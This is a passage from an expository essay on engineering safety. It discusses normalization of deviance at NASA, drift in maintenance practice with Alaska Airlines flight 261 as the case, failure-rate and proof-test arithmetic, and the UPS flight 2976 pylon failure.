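This reversal decides the outcome whenever the evidence is poor. If engineers can't tell whether a cold seal will hold, the launch stops under a rule that requires proof of safety but goes ahead under one that requires proof of danger. Accepting a hazard also helps to keep the evidence poor. Because NASA had classed the seals as tolerable, nobody had given priority to cold-weather tests, and the engineers then lost the argument for lack of results.

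Engineers faced the same problem during Columbia's last flight. They wanted images of the wing to see whether the foam had damaged it. Managers asked them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for the images, which they could hardly do without already knowing about the damage.

Requiring proof of danger has a practical defence. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the Columbia investigation, pointed out at a hearing that a programme like the Shuttle must settle thousands of engineering questions and can't refer each one to senior managers. If any hunch could stop a launch, the Shuttle might never have flown. But the two warnings had a stronger basis than an ordinary hunch, because the cold and the size of the foam strike were both outside all previous experience, so past flights offered little reassurance about either. Delaying Challenger until it was warmer, or asking for pictures of Columbia,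 would also have been a small disruption compared with losing a Shuttle.

### What the temperature data could have shown

Thiokol's engineers had more evidence than they used. The Rogers Commission's report includes two graphs of seal damage against temperature, one with only the flights that had damage and the other with all flights. A teaching text from the University of Waterloo uses the conference before the launch to show what can go wrong when people judge a trend from only part of the data.

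An invented example shows why the undamaged flights matter. Suppose three cold launches and three warm ones had seal damage. On a graph of just those six flights, temperature seems irrelevant. But if there were three cold launches and twenty warm ones in total, damage occurred on every cold launch and on 15 percent of the warm ones.

The Waterloo text draws on a 1989 analysis by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, who used data from the 23 launches before the accident. They fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an event varies with other factors, in this case temperature. They found strong evidence that cold increased seal damage. At 31°F (about −1°C), the temperature at launch, they estimated the probability of a catastrophic seal failure in the booster joints at 13 percent or more. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F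 (about 16°C) would have reduced the probability to about 2 percent.

The estimate for 31°F is uncertain because the statisticians had to extrapolate from launches in warmer weather. They also knew from the accident which variable to examine, while the engineers had a few hours to consider many possible causes of erosion, including stray lint in a joint. Still, all the data existed before the launch. Even the warm-weather figure is alarming, since a 2 percent chance of catastrophe is one in fifty. Feynman independently put the Shuttle's chance of failure at about one percent.

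### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent nine years studying the Challenger decision, called the process *normalization of deviance*, in which repeated departures from a standard come to seem normal because no disaster follows. In testimony reprinted in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume VI* (2003), she rejected the idea that NASA's engineers were incompetent or its managers unethical. Most of them followed the rules, and she thought following so many rules made them more confident that it was safe to fly.

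Everyone expected a reusable spacecraft to come back with some damage, so an anomaly did not seem alarming in itself. When engineers analysed the first seal erosion and accepted it, they set a precedent. They could then compare the next case with the last one they had accepted instead of with the original design.

The warnings were also hard to interpret at the time. Vaughan distinguishes mixed signals, such as a damaged flight followed by several good ones, from weak signals, whose meaning was unclear when they appeared. Once erosion happened on most flights, it became a routine signal that people hardly noticed.

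The organisation made these judgements hard to reverse. Engineers had to agree on a single position before a review, so senior managers often didn't see their doubts. When reviewers challenged the analysis, the engineers usually did more work to support their original recommendation. Tentative judgements looked like firm conclusions by the time they reached the top. Budget cuts had also weakened the safety staff, who might have noticed the trend. The most serious category of problem contained 978 items at one point, which was too many for it to be much help in setting priorities.

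Vaughan proposed treating any anomaly the design did not predict as a warning, even if it did no harm. She accepted that nobody should launch on a hunch, but thought an engineer's hunch should be enough to raise a concern when good data are missing.

### Experiments on near misses

Vaughan's account depends partly on how people respond to a narrow escape, which psychologists can study under controlled conditions. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that managers judge a near miss as a success and so feel safer. They distinguished this feeling from the calculated statistical risk. The paper's supplement shows that participants in the second experiment received failure data, and that only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. The experiment can therefore separate the effect of reading about near misses from that of the failure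 data.

The Shuttle managers were in a different position because nobody had given them a reliable failure rate. They could reasonably treat each flight that survived a foam loss as some evidence of safety, but three such flights were too few to justify their claim that foam had never been a safety issue.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) extended the research to hurricanes and to an oil rig in the path of a storm. According to its summary, quoted by the security writer Schneier in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people make riskier decisions when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Other near misses prompt people to act. Dillon's *Close encounters* also describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. The first missed South Carolina, but the study found no sign that this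 false alarm made residents less willing to evacuate for the second.

NASA's response to near misses varied. In 1988 debris from a booster knocked a tile off Atlantis, and the crew inspected the damage in orbit with a camera. The missing tile happened to have covered a thick aluminium plate, and the commander later said that hot gas might have burnt through without it. NASA treated the damage as serious and improved the booster material that had come off. The investigators also recommended looking for ways to eliminate debris or limit the damage it did. Fourteen years later, managers declined to have Columbia's crew inspect the wing.

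The experiments therefore support one part of Vaughan's explanation, that surviving a danger can make people underestimate it. The participants responded individually to a described situation, so the experiments can't show how much this tendency contributed to decisions that large groups of specialists made over twenty years.

### Did managers knowingly trade safety for schedule?

A rival explanation is that managers knew they were taking a serious risk and took it to stay on schedule. Feynman compared the Shuttle launches to Russian roulette. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the Rogers Commission thought the danger from the joints was something that Thiokol's and Marshall's managers either knew about or ought to have known about.

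Schedule pressure was strong before the Columbia accident. NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and its headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. If STS-113 had slipped past early December 2002, the station's crew would have exceeded their 180-day limit in orbit. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but many of their staff said there was, and the Board believed the staff.

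Yet NASA was willing to stop flying for problems it considered dangerous. In the summer of 2002 it grounded the whole fleet over technical problems found during maintenance, even though it badly needed the time. Managers who were knowingly risking the crew's lives to protect the schedule would probably have kept flying then too. There is also no record of growing alarm about the foam. Even after the accident, the Shuttle programme manager doubted that foam was the cause.

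Normalization explains why managers were not afraid of foam, but not why they suddenly stopped treating ramp losses as in-flight anomalies in October 2002. Schedule pressure better explains that change, because an open anomaly could have delayed the next launch. The most plausible account of Columbia is that years of harmless losses made the risk seem small, and schedule pressure then discouraged managers from checking.

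The case for a knowing trade-off is stronger for Challenger. Mulloy had imposed a formal constraint and then waived it, and Thiokol's managers heard their own engineers argue against the launch. They knew they were accepting a risk, but they probably thought it was far below 13 percent.

### The charge of hindsight

Vaughan accused Feynman of hindsight, and her own theory is open to the same charge. We know which anomalies destroyed the two Shuttles, so we can pick them out and arrange the decisions about them into a path towards disaster. If neither Shuttle had been lost, people might have called the same decisions learning from experience, and they might have been right about some of them. An organisation that never relaxed a requirement after new evidence would keep many pointless rules.

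The charge of hindsight is weaker where warnings came before the accident. The design rule against debris was decades old. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board records that in 1999, after several close calls, a team appointed by NASA warned that the Shuttle programme was using past success to justify more risk. Without knowing what would happen to Columbia, anyone at the October 2002 review could also have checked whether the ramp's design had changed or asked why the safety office had counted only 61 flights.

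It is much harder to say how dangerous normalisation is in general. In 2023 Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of it. A review like this can show that researchers have recognised the same pattern in different workplaces, and which conditions they have linked to it. It can show how often the pattern leads to an accident only if the studies also include similar organisations that tolerated departures from their standards without having an accident. Researchers usually study an organisation closely because something went wrong there, so they can easily miss the harmless cases. Most of the 978 items on NASA's most serious list never destroyed a Shuttle, and nobody knows how many of them NASA had normalised.

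Seven members of the group that monitored NASA's recovery from the Columbia accident recorded their observations before the next Shuttle launched, which reduced the influence of hindsight. Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, described a NASA document on risk acceptance that listed known risks as "accepted" without giving reasons. It had no named authors and no approval signatures. They also saw mandatory requirements become "goals" when these proved difficult to meet. At one review, a senior manager said that equipment did not have to be certified to fly, and nobody in the room objected.

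## How safety controls weaken during ordinary work

NASA's managers discussed foam and seals in formal reviews, so investigators could later trace who had accepted which risks. Safety controls can also weaken during routine work, without anyone deciding to take more risk. In this kind of control drift, the control stays on the list of safeguards and people still rely on it, but it protects less than it used to.

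Sometimes a control loses most of its effect suddenly. Suppose a fitter closes the pipe between the factory's air tank and its relief valve to stop a leak, then forgets to reopen it. The valve can no longer protect the tank, although it would still pass any test on a workbench. In the earlier invented figures, the yearly chance of a burst was one in a thousand. That chance rises to about 1.3 in a thousand if the pipe stays closed for one day a year, and to about nine in a thousand if it stays closed for thirty.

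Other changes are slower and leave the factory's list of controls the same. If the factory tests the valve every two years instead of every year, a stuck valve will on average go unnoticed for twice as long. If 99 out of 100 pressure alarms come from a faulty sensor, an operator who silences them is nearly always right, and will probably silence the real one too. After staff cuts, one fitter may still sign every inspection but spend ten minutes on each instead of an hour. Once the engineer who knew why the tank room is kept locked has retired, her successor may see the lock as a nuisance, and the night shift may start propping the door open.

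### Explanations of drift

The Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed an influential model of everyday work in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). In the model, work moves within three limits. Beyond the first the organisation can't cover its costs, beyond the second the staff can't cope with the workload, and beyond the third an accident can happen. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first limit, and staff find easier methods to stay away from the second. Both tend to move work towards the third. People soon notice overspending or exhaustion, but they may get no warning that an accident is close, because weakening one safeguard has no visible effect while the others hold.

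If Rasmussen is right, several controls should weaken over the same period, and faster when money or time is short. Dismissing the person who made the last mistake should change little, because the replacement will face the same pressures.

In April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, a US Army officer, explained the accident by "practical drift", which he defined as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed the military investigation of the accident in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997).

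Written orders required fighters to search the zone before other aircraft entered it. In practice, helicopter crews often went in first and used an identification code meant for flights outside the zone. This had caused no accident before. But the fighter pilots believed they were the first to enter that day, so they were ready to see any aircraft already there as hostile, and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters.

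On Snook's account, a group may drop a rule simply because it doesn't suit the local work, even without cost pressure. The shortcut is safe until somebody else relies on the rule it replaced, so the danger is greatest when groups that normally work apart suddenly depend on each other.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a set of constraints that an organisation must keep enforcing. One constraint for the tank is that the pressure must never exceed what the steel can hold. To enforce it, someone needs the responsibility and power to act, and current information about the pressure and the condition of the controls. On her account, a control will weaken wherever one of these is missing, even in a rich organisation whose staff follow every rule. The factory can check for this before any accident by asking who would find out if the valve stuck, and how soon. *Drift Correction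 (glossary)*, an entry in the systems engineering encyclopaedia SEBoK, adapts Leveson and colleagues' design principle of monitoring a system's drift towards greater risk and responding to it.

Safety researcher Sidney Dekker's "drift into failure" is most similar to Rasmussen's model and also starts with competition and scarce resources. Dekker adds that people judge each small step against the previous one, as in the normalization of deviance at NASA, and that regulators can contribute by approving the steps. He expects investigators to find no single decision bad enough to explain the accident. That prediction is harder to test than Leveson's, because almost any organisation's history can be described as a series of small steps.

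### Alaska Airlines flight 261

On 31 January 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-83 airliner crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The pilots had lost control of the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that helps keep the nose level. A motor adjusted its angle by turning a long screw, the *jackscrew*, inside a nut. The nut's threads had worn so thin that the screw sheared them off, and there was no backup to hold the stabiliser in place.

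The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the maintenance history in *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003). The airline had two main controls against wear. Mechanics greased the jackscrew to slow it, and at longer intervals they measured how loosely the screw fitted the nut to gauge it. The table shows how the intervals changed and what is known about the approvals by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines.

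| Date | Lubrication interval (flight hours) | Wear check interval (flight hours) | Approval and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | 700 | 5,000 | FAA approved the airline's first MD-80 programme, which used industry guidance |
| March 1987 | 500 | 5,000 | Unknown |
| July 1988 | 1,000 | 26 months, about 6,400 | FAA approved; evidence unknown |
| February 1991 | 1,200 | No change | FAA approved; evidence unknown |
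| December 1994 | 1,600 | No change | FAA approved; evidence unknown |
| April 1996 | No change | 30 months, about 9,550 | FAA approved, on the maintenance histories of five aircraft |
| July 1996 | 8 months, about 2,550 | No change | FAA accepted, on the manufacturer's new interval of 3,600 hours |
| April 2000, after the accident | 650 | 2,000 | FAA ordered the shorter intervals |

Between 1987 and 1996 the lubrication interval became about five times as long, and the interval between wear checks nearly doubled.

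### How reasonable steps removed the margin

The airline extended the time between "A checks", a type of routine inspection, from 125 flight hours to 150 in 1991 and to 200 in 1994. The instruction to grease the jackscrew at every eighth A check did not change, so the time between greasings rose from 1,000 flight hours to 1,600. Someone who approved a modest change to A checks could easily have overlooked its effect on lubrication.

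The manufacturer's recommendation of 3,600 hours, which made the July 1996 extension to 2,550 hours look cautious, had a weak basis. A 1964 engineering document for the DC-9, the MD-80's predecessor, had specified 300 to 350 hours, and the manufacturer's first maintenance plans had specified 600 to 900. The NTSB found that the people who set the 3,600-hour interval had not considered the earlier recommendation. The design engineers did not know about the change. An FAA official who chaired the review testified that reliability data supported the longer interval, but also said the reviewers had extended a whole package of tasks without analysing each one.

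The airline had treated the wear check in a similar way three months earlier. It examined the records of five aircraft from a fleet of just over 40 and identified two lubrication tasks that needed shorter intervals, neither of them on the jackscrew. It did not consider the wear check separately. The NTSB objected that the airline and the FAA had apparently treated the jackscrew's lack of significant maintenance history as enough reason to wait longer between checks. At that time, mechanics did not have to record wear measurements that were within limits, so the five aircraft's records could have shown no problem while the nuts were wearing.

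Wear depends on flying time, so measuring the intervals in months concealed how much they had grown. The interval increased by 15 percent in months, from 26 to 30, but by about 49 percent in flight hours, from 6,400 to 9,550. At the 1988 rate of flying, 30 months would have been only about 7,400 hours, so most of the increase in hours came from flying each aircraft more. No other American airline then had a calendar limit for these tasks without also having a limit in flight hours.

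The extensions also reinforced each other. In 1987 mechanics would have greased the jackscrew about ten times between wear checks, but by late 1996 they would have greased it fewer than four times. If they missed one lubrication, the jackscrew went 1,000 hours between greasings under the 1987 schedule and about 5,100 under the 1996 schedule. The airline had made a missed lubrication more harmful and had also lengthened the time before a wear check could find the damage.

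The aircraft that crashed had its last wear check in September 1997. A mechanic and an inspector measured the play between screw and nut at 0.040 inches, the permitted maximum, and planned to replace the nut. The inspector later asked how much further the wear had to go before it was out of limits, "especially if you got another two years" until the next check. Three days after the first measurement, a lead mechanic on another shift cancelled the replacement because the result was within the limit. He ordered a second check, which gave 0.033 inches five times, and the aircraft went back into service. His decision followed the rules, but the time until the next check had grown while the limit had stayed the same.

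The aircraft then flew for almost 9,000 more hours. Its next check was due in March 2000, two months after the crash. Even at the manufacturer's interval of 7,000 or 7,200 hours, mechanics would have checked it roughly 1,800 hours before the accident.

A mechanic in San Francisco signed off the last greasing of the jackscrew in September 1999, four months before the crash. He said the job took about an hour, while Boeing, which had taken over the manufacturer, estimated about 4.5 person-hours. When investigators asked how he knew he was doing it properly and when to stop pumping grease, he answered, "I don't." The investigators found no usable grease on the working part of the screw. The passage that should have carried grease into the nut was plugged with dry residue, as the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* also records.

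The long interval was only part of the reason the nut wore out. US Airways lubricated its jackscrews at the same interval, about 2,500 hours. The Seattle Times reported in *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) that after the accident US Airways found no reportable problems in 62 aircraft of this type, while Alaska found problems in six of its 34. If six problems had occurred at random across both fleets, the chance of all six being at Alaska would be about 1 in 700, so the quality of the work probably differed between the airlines. The NTSB also reasoned that if properly applied grease did not last eight months, Alaska's whole fleet would have worn too fast, which it had not. It concluded that at least one lubrication had been missed or inadequate, and that the longer intervals made such a failure more dangerous. Boeing's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Submission*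 also blamed a long period of inadequate lubrication combined with longer intervals between wear checks.

Snook's theory fits the San Francisco mechanic, whose practice had drifted from the written procedure. It doesn't explain the longer intervals, because the airline changed the written rule. A mechanic who followed the schedule would still have waited 2,550 hours. Rasmussen's model better explains why both controls weakened while the airline was using its aircraft more heavily, though heavier use is only indirect evidence of cost pressure.

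Leveson's account points to missing information, and there is good evidence for this. The FAA inspector formerly responsible for the airline testified that after the FAA changed its oversight system in October 1998, "nobody was out there looking at the carrier". His office warned in November 1999 that it had too few inspectors and that the risk of accidents at Alaska was rising. The accident also fits Dekker's claim that regulators can contribute to drift. Carol Carmody, the NTSB's acting chairwoman, said the FAA had "failed miserably", according to The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002). But Dekker used this accident to develop his theory, so it isn't an independent test of it.

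### Assessing each change before it happens

The first countermeasure is *management of change*, a procedure that requires someone to assess how a change will affect safety before anyone makes it. It should cover changes to maintenance intervals, staffing and materials, as well as new equipment.

Alaska Airlines had an approval procedure but didn't follow it when it changed the jackscrew's grease in 1997. The form for the change lacked several required signatures, and someone had struck out two of the blank signature boxes by hand. Two engineering managers later agreed that an internal board should have approved the change, but neither could explain how it had gone ahead without approval. The manufacturer had raised "no technical objection", but it warned that the new grease seemed to wash off somewhat more easily and might need more frequent application. The manufacturer also made the airline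 responsible for watching for problems. The airline did no specific monitoring, although it had extended the lubrication interval the year before.

The NTSB found that the new grease did not cause the excessive wear, but the episode shows why a change can be hard to judge in isolation. A grease that washes off slightly sooner may be adequate if it is reapplied every 500 hours but inadequate if it is reapplied every 2,550. Many organisations exempt like-for-like replacements from this kind of assessment, and one approved grease can easily look like a like-for-like replacement for another.

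After the accident, the NTSB recommended that airlines give the FAA technical data for each maintenance task before changing its interval, if the change could affect a critical component. The intervals were to reflect the original designers' assumptions and leave a margin for a missed or badly done task. If these requirements had applied in 1996, the airline would have had to explain why it was extending the interval from 350 hours to 2,550.

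### Keeping track of bypasses

A *bypass register* lists every safety control that someone has temporarily switched off, blocked or weakened, with the reason, the person responsible, the substitute protection and the time by which the control must be working again. If a fitter closes the pipe to a compressor's relief valve, the entry might require the compressor to stay off until he reopens the pipe, by six o'clock that evening. If he needs longer, he has to ask someone more senior. The next shift reads the register before starting work.

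The time limit serves the same purpose as the expiry date on an accepted risk, and it also makes repeated bypasses easier to notice. If operators have to bypass the same alarm every week, the factory should repair or redesign the alarm instead of granting another extension.

Airlines also need to track work they put off. In April 2000 an FAA team inspected Alaska Airlines and found that the airline lacked control of its deferral systems. A register can only contain the bypasses that people report, so somebody also has to walk round the plant and check the register against what is there.

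### Comparing the procedure with the work

A supervisor who reads only signed task cards will usually conclude that people are following the procedure, but someone has to watch the work to find out whether they are. NTSB investigators watched mechanics from two operators lubricate jackscrews and saw many differences in how they applied the grease, with some methods leaving part of the screw ungreased. The FAA team found that Alaska Airlines' maintenance manual did not describe the procedures its mechanics used.

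Checking how long jobs take can be an easy way to spot skipped steps. If a job that should take more than four hours repeatedly takes one hour, either the estimate is wrong or mechanics are leaving something out.

When practice and procedure differ, the procedure may be what needs changing. Mechanics greased the jackscrew through small openings, one of them four inches by six, and a hand in the opening blocked the view. The San Francisco mechanic said they usually did the job outdoors in the evening, sometimes in the rain. The NTSB recommended larger access panels and a second person's signature. The panels would make the job easier to do well, but a signature helps only if the inspector can see the grease. If managers punish every difference they find, mechanics will probably learn to follow the procedure only when someone is watching.

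### Adding up the small changes

Even when each change is properly assessed, the combined change can be too large. Alaska Airlines' programme allowed it to extend the interval between periodic checks by up to 10 percent of the current interval without FAA approval. Eight extensions of 10 percent would more than double the interval, because 1.1⁸ is about 2.14. A better rule would apply the 10 percent limit to the total change since the last full engineering analysis. A second 10 percent extension would then require approval, because it would bring the total to 21 percent.

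A cumulative review lists together all the changes that affect one hazard and compares the present arrangement with the original. By the end of 1998, a review of the jackscrew would have shown a lubrication interval five times as long as in 1987, a wear-check interval nearly twice as long, heavier use of each aircraft, a grease with no track record on the MD-80 and less frequent FAA visits. An engineer would be unlikely to approve all these changes as a single proposal. The NTSB asked the FAA to review every maintenance interval for critical components this way. It wanted the comparison to include earlier aircraft models, so that a manufacturer could not hide an extension by introducing a new model with a longer interval from the start.

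### Can anyone recognise drift before an accident?

In *Drift, adaptation, resilience and reliability* (2019), Kenneth Pettersen and Paul Schulman objected to the idea of drift itself. Researchers mostly identify drift by looking back from an accident, and people also depart from procedures in ways that make work safer. If "drift" just means adaptation that ended badly, the term doesn't explain why the accident happened.

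Studies of normalization can easily miss the cases where no accident followed. *Reflections on Resilience*, an article by the software company vArmour, quotes Leveson and colleagues as writing that organisations usually drift towards greater risk before a major accident. Even if that is true, it may be of little use for predicting accidents. Suppose that nine out of ten plants with accidents had drifted beforehand, but so had eight out of ten plants without accidents. Finding drift at a plant would then raise the estimated odds of an accident by only an eighth.

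Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a summary of Rasmussen's paper, explains his view that people never follow rules to the letter. Workers can bring a plant almost to a halt by obeying every rule exactly, which is why "working to rule" is a form of industrial action. Snook seems to have had doubts about the word "drift", since one heading in Snook's conclusion reads "On Practical Drift: Or Is It Sailing?" The word implies that nobody is steering, but people usually change their methods for a reason.

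An Oakland mechanic probably did a better job of greasing the jackscrew threads by going beyond the instructions. Alaska's task card specified a "light coat" of grease. The mechanic told investigators that he didn't think brushing it on was enough, so he added a big handful. The San Francisco mechanic followed the card more closely and painted on "a real light coat". Later demonstrations showed that grease spread best when mechanics covered all the exposed threads and filled the valleys between them.

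An organisation can tell whether a change in practice is harmful only by testing whether the control still does its job, with enough margin, under the conditions in which people will need it. The distance between practice and procedure doesn't show this. The change is a useful adaptation if performance holds up or improves in the test, and harmful drift if performance falls below what the safety case assumes, even if no accident follows.

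The test also has to include everyone who relies on the control. Flying into the zone early worked well for the Black Hawk crews. People would have seen the danger only by asking the fighter pilots whether they expected helicopters to already be there when they arrived.

The airline could have decided before each extension how fast a jackscrew nut should wear, then measured the wear afterwards. It would have needed to measure most of the fleet. The NTSB found that the nuts on three of Alaska's 34 aircraft, including the one that crashed, had worn much too fast. A random sample of five aircraft, the number the airline used in 1996, would miss all three about 61 percent of the time. The airline would have had to measure 21 aircraft to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the three.

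## Testing physical components for wear and hidden failure

The wear on Alaska Airlines' jackscrew nuts built up gradually, and mechanics could have measured it with a gauge at any time. Other components crack where nobody can see them, or stand idle for years and fail without any sign. How often an organisation should test a component depends on how its chance of failure changes with age and how much warning a fault gives.

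### How failure rates change with age

*Early failures* come from faults in manufacture or installation. They become rarer with time because the faulty parts soon fail and drop out of use. Robert Thompson, who managed the Space Shuttle programme from 1970 to 1981, described one to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. NASA lost a test version of the Shuttle's main propulsion system because a supplier had mixed two metals on one reel of welding wire. NASA had learned from an earlier programme to test the wire it was about to use before any critical weld, but the Shuttle team overlooked this lesson at first.

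*Random failures* come from events such as lightning or a stray blow, which are about equally likely at any age. *Wear-out failures* become more common as cracks grow, metal corrodes and rubber hardens. If a component is prone to all three, a graph of its failure rate against age looks like a bathtub, with high ends and a flat middle.

The failure rate at a given age is the chance, per unit of time, that a part which has survived so far will fail next. The Weibull model, named after a Swedish engineer, describes each part of the bathtub with the same formula:

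h(t) = (b/c)(t/c)^(b−1)

Here h(t) is the failure rate at age t, and the time scale c is the age by which about 63 percent of parts have failed. The failure rate falls with age if the shape parameter b is below 1, stays constant if b is 1 and rises if b is above 1.

With b = 3, the formula becomes h(t) = 3t²/c³, so tripling the age multiplies the failure rate by nine. If relief valves like the factory's wear out in this way, with c at 30 years, their failure rate is about 0.28 percent a year at age 5 and 2.5 percent at age 15.

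A good record for young valves is therefore weak evidence about old ones. With these figures, a group of 100 new valves has a 63 percent chance of having no failures in its first five years. Between the ages of 10 and 15, about eight of the 100 would fail.

The value of b also determines whether it is worth replacing old parts that still work. If b is 3, a new valve is much safer than an old one. If b is 1, the old valve is as good as new, so replacing it achieves nothing. If b is below 1, replacement increases the risk, because the new valve may have a manufacturing fault that would already have made the old one fail. Estimating b requires failures at a range of ages, and a factory that replaces its valves early as a precaution will have recorded very few.

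### Crack growth and the time between inspections

A fatigue crack grows a little each time the load on a part rises and falls, for example on each flight. Long cracks grow faster than short ones. Suppose the growth per flight is proportional to the square of the crack's length, inspectors can find a crack once it is 2 mm long, and the part breaks when the crack reaches 20 mm. The number of flights a crack needs to grow from length x to length y is then proportional to 1/x − 1/y. Growing from 1 mm to 2 mm takes 0.5 units of time, and growing from 2 mm to 20 mm takes 0.45. An instrument that found cracks at 1 mm would more than double the warning time, from 0.45 units to 0.95.

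Inspections have to be closer together than the interval between detectable damage and failure. Otherwise a crack can become detectable just after one inspection and break the part before the next. If that interval is 6,000 flights, inspecting every 6,000 flights gives inspectors one chance to find each crack, and inspecting every 2,000 gives them three. If they find 80 percent of detectable cracks each time, and their misses are independent, the chance of missing a crack altogether falls from 20 percent to 0.8 percent. But the misses are often not independent, because an inspector who can't see behind a bracket will miss a crack there every time.

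Corrosion depends mostly on time and surroundings, so it continues while an aircraft is parked. An inspection limit counted in months therefore suits corrosion, while one counted in flights suits cracks. A part that can suffer both needs both limits, with an inspection at whichever comes first.

The safe interval can also shrink. Suppose the wall of the factory's tank is 10 mm thick and must stay above 6 mm, a gauge can reliably detect a loss of 1 mm, and the wall corrodes by 0.5 mm a year. The corrosion takes six years to go from detectable to dangerous, so an inspection every five years is just enough. If damper air doubles the rate, it takes only three years, and the five-year schedule is no longer safe.

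### Proof tests and the arithmetic of hidden failure

A relief valve that has stuck shut looks like a working one until the pressure rises. In a *proof test*, people make a standby device like this perform its function on a schedule, to discover a hidden failure before they need the device.

Suppose that the device has a constant rate r of dangerous failures that nobody would notice without a test, and that the tests are a time T apart. The chance that it fails between two tests is roughly r × T. On average the failure happens halfway through the interval, so the device is out of action for T/2 before the next test reveals it. The share of time for which it is out of action is therefore:

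(r × T) × (T/2) / T = r × T / 2

This is also the average probability of failure on demand if demands come at random times. For a device with 2 dangerous undetected failures per million hours, tested every year (8,760 hours), it is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0088. The international standard IEC 61508 uses this average to sort safety functions into safety integrity levels. Level 2 covers averages from 0.001 up to 0.01, so the device just qualifies.

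That result depends on a perfect test. Suppose instead that the test can find failure modes that make up only 90 percent of the rate, and that the device serves for ten years (87,600 hours) before the factory replaces it. The other 10 percent of failures then stay hidden until the replacement:

| Failures | Calculation | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the yearly test | 0.9 × 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 | 0.0079 |
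| Hidden until replacement | 0.1 × 0.000002 × 87,600 / 2 | 0.0088 |
| Total | | 0.017 |

The total is outside the range for level 2. The tenth of failures that the test misses adds more to the total than the other nine-tenths, because each missed failure lasts about ten times as long. The ten-year average also does not show that the yearly figure rises from about 0.009 in the first year to about 0.025 in the last.

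Repeating the same test more often doesn't solve this. With a test every six months, the average is still 0.013. Keeping the yearly test and adding a complete overhaul every two years, which finds every fault, lowers the average to 0.0096. Frequent tests also add risk if the plant keeps running while the device is disconnected. An eight-hour test adds about 0.0009 if done once a year but 0.011 if done every month, which alone would disqualify the device from level 2.

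In the earlier example, the factory's relief valve failed one time in a hundred when needed. With yearly tests, this corresponds to one hidden failure every 50 years. Testing every two years would double the valve's chance of failing when needed to one in fifty, and the yearly chance of a burst to two in a thousand. If the valve wears out, its rate of hidden failures, r, rises with age, and a calculation based on its early years will underestimate the risk.

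### What failed tests show

Organisations can check assumptions like these against their test results. Norway's offshore safety regulator does this across the industry in its annual reports on risk levels. Oil and gas companies tell the regulator how many times they tested safety equipment, such as gas detectors and emergency shutdown valves, and how many of those tests the equipment failed.

Under the assumptions above, the share of tests that fail is r × T, twice the average probability of failure on demand, because each test takes place at the end of the interval, when the device is most likely to have failed. If 2 percent of valves fail a yearly test, the average probability of failure on demand is about 1 percent. A company that tests identical equipment twice as often will also report half the share of failed tests.

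Pooled failure rates can hide a bad site. Suppose ten platforms each test 100 valves, and nine of them have one failure each while the tenth has eleven. The overall failure rate is 2 percent, but the tenth platform's rate is 11 percent. Measured rates are also too low if fitters loosen stiff valves before the official test, because nobody will have loosened them before an emergency.

### UPS flight 2976

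On 4 November 2025 the left engine of UPS flight 2976, an MD-11 cargo aircraft, tore off during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky. The *pylon*, the structure that joined the engine to the wing, came off with it. The aircraft crashed into buildings near the airport, killing the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. LEX18's *Louisville marks one year since deadly UPS flight crash that killed 15* reports that the NTSB was still investigating a year later and had not published a probable cause, but the physical evidence is already fairly clear.

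At the back of the pylon, two metal lugs held a bearing, a steel ball inside a steel ring called the *race*. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes fatigue cracks in both lugs and a race that had split in two all the way round. A later laboratory examination found fatigue cracks in the race too. They had started at a groove on its inner surface and made up about 75 percent of the fracture, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*.

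Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) describes ten earlier failures of such bearings, the first in 2002, when the race broke in half and one lug bent. In September 2007 a maintenance company found a broken race and a cracked lug on an aircraft that had made only 6,058 flights. Boeing, which had taken over the MD-11's manufacturer, referred the case to its safety review board, which concluded that it was "not a safety issue". The board reasoned that the crack in the lug would hardly grow, that one lug would hold if the other failed, and that mechanics would see the assembly every 30 months.

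Both lugs broke in the accident, which disproved the second reason. They were not independent safeguards, because they held the same bearing and its failure could damage both. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause defeats several supposedly separate safeguards. Suppose each lug has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking over some period. If the two break independently, the chance of losing both is one in a million. If one break in twenty has a cause that also breaks the other lug, the chance rises to about one in 20,000.

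The 30-month figure did not apply to the aircraft that crashed either. Boeing had assumed that airlines would alternate two kinds of visual inspection, each on a 60-month schedule, so that one took place every 30 months. UPS did both every 72 months. The NTSB found that both were last done on 28 October 2021, four years before the crash, and neither was due again until two years after it.

### What Boeing told operators

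Boeing wrote to airlines about the bearings in 2008 and 2011. In its first letter, it described only the 2007 case, left out the cracked lug and called the existing inspections sufficient, Aviation Week reported. By the second letter, it knew of more cases, including another with a deformed lug, but again did not mention lug damage.

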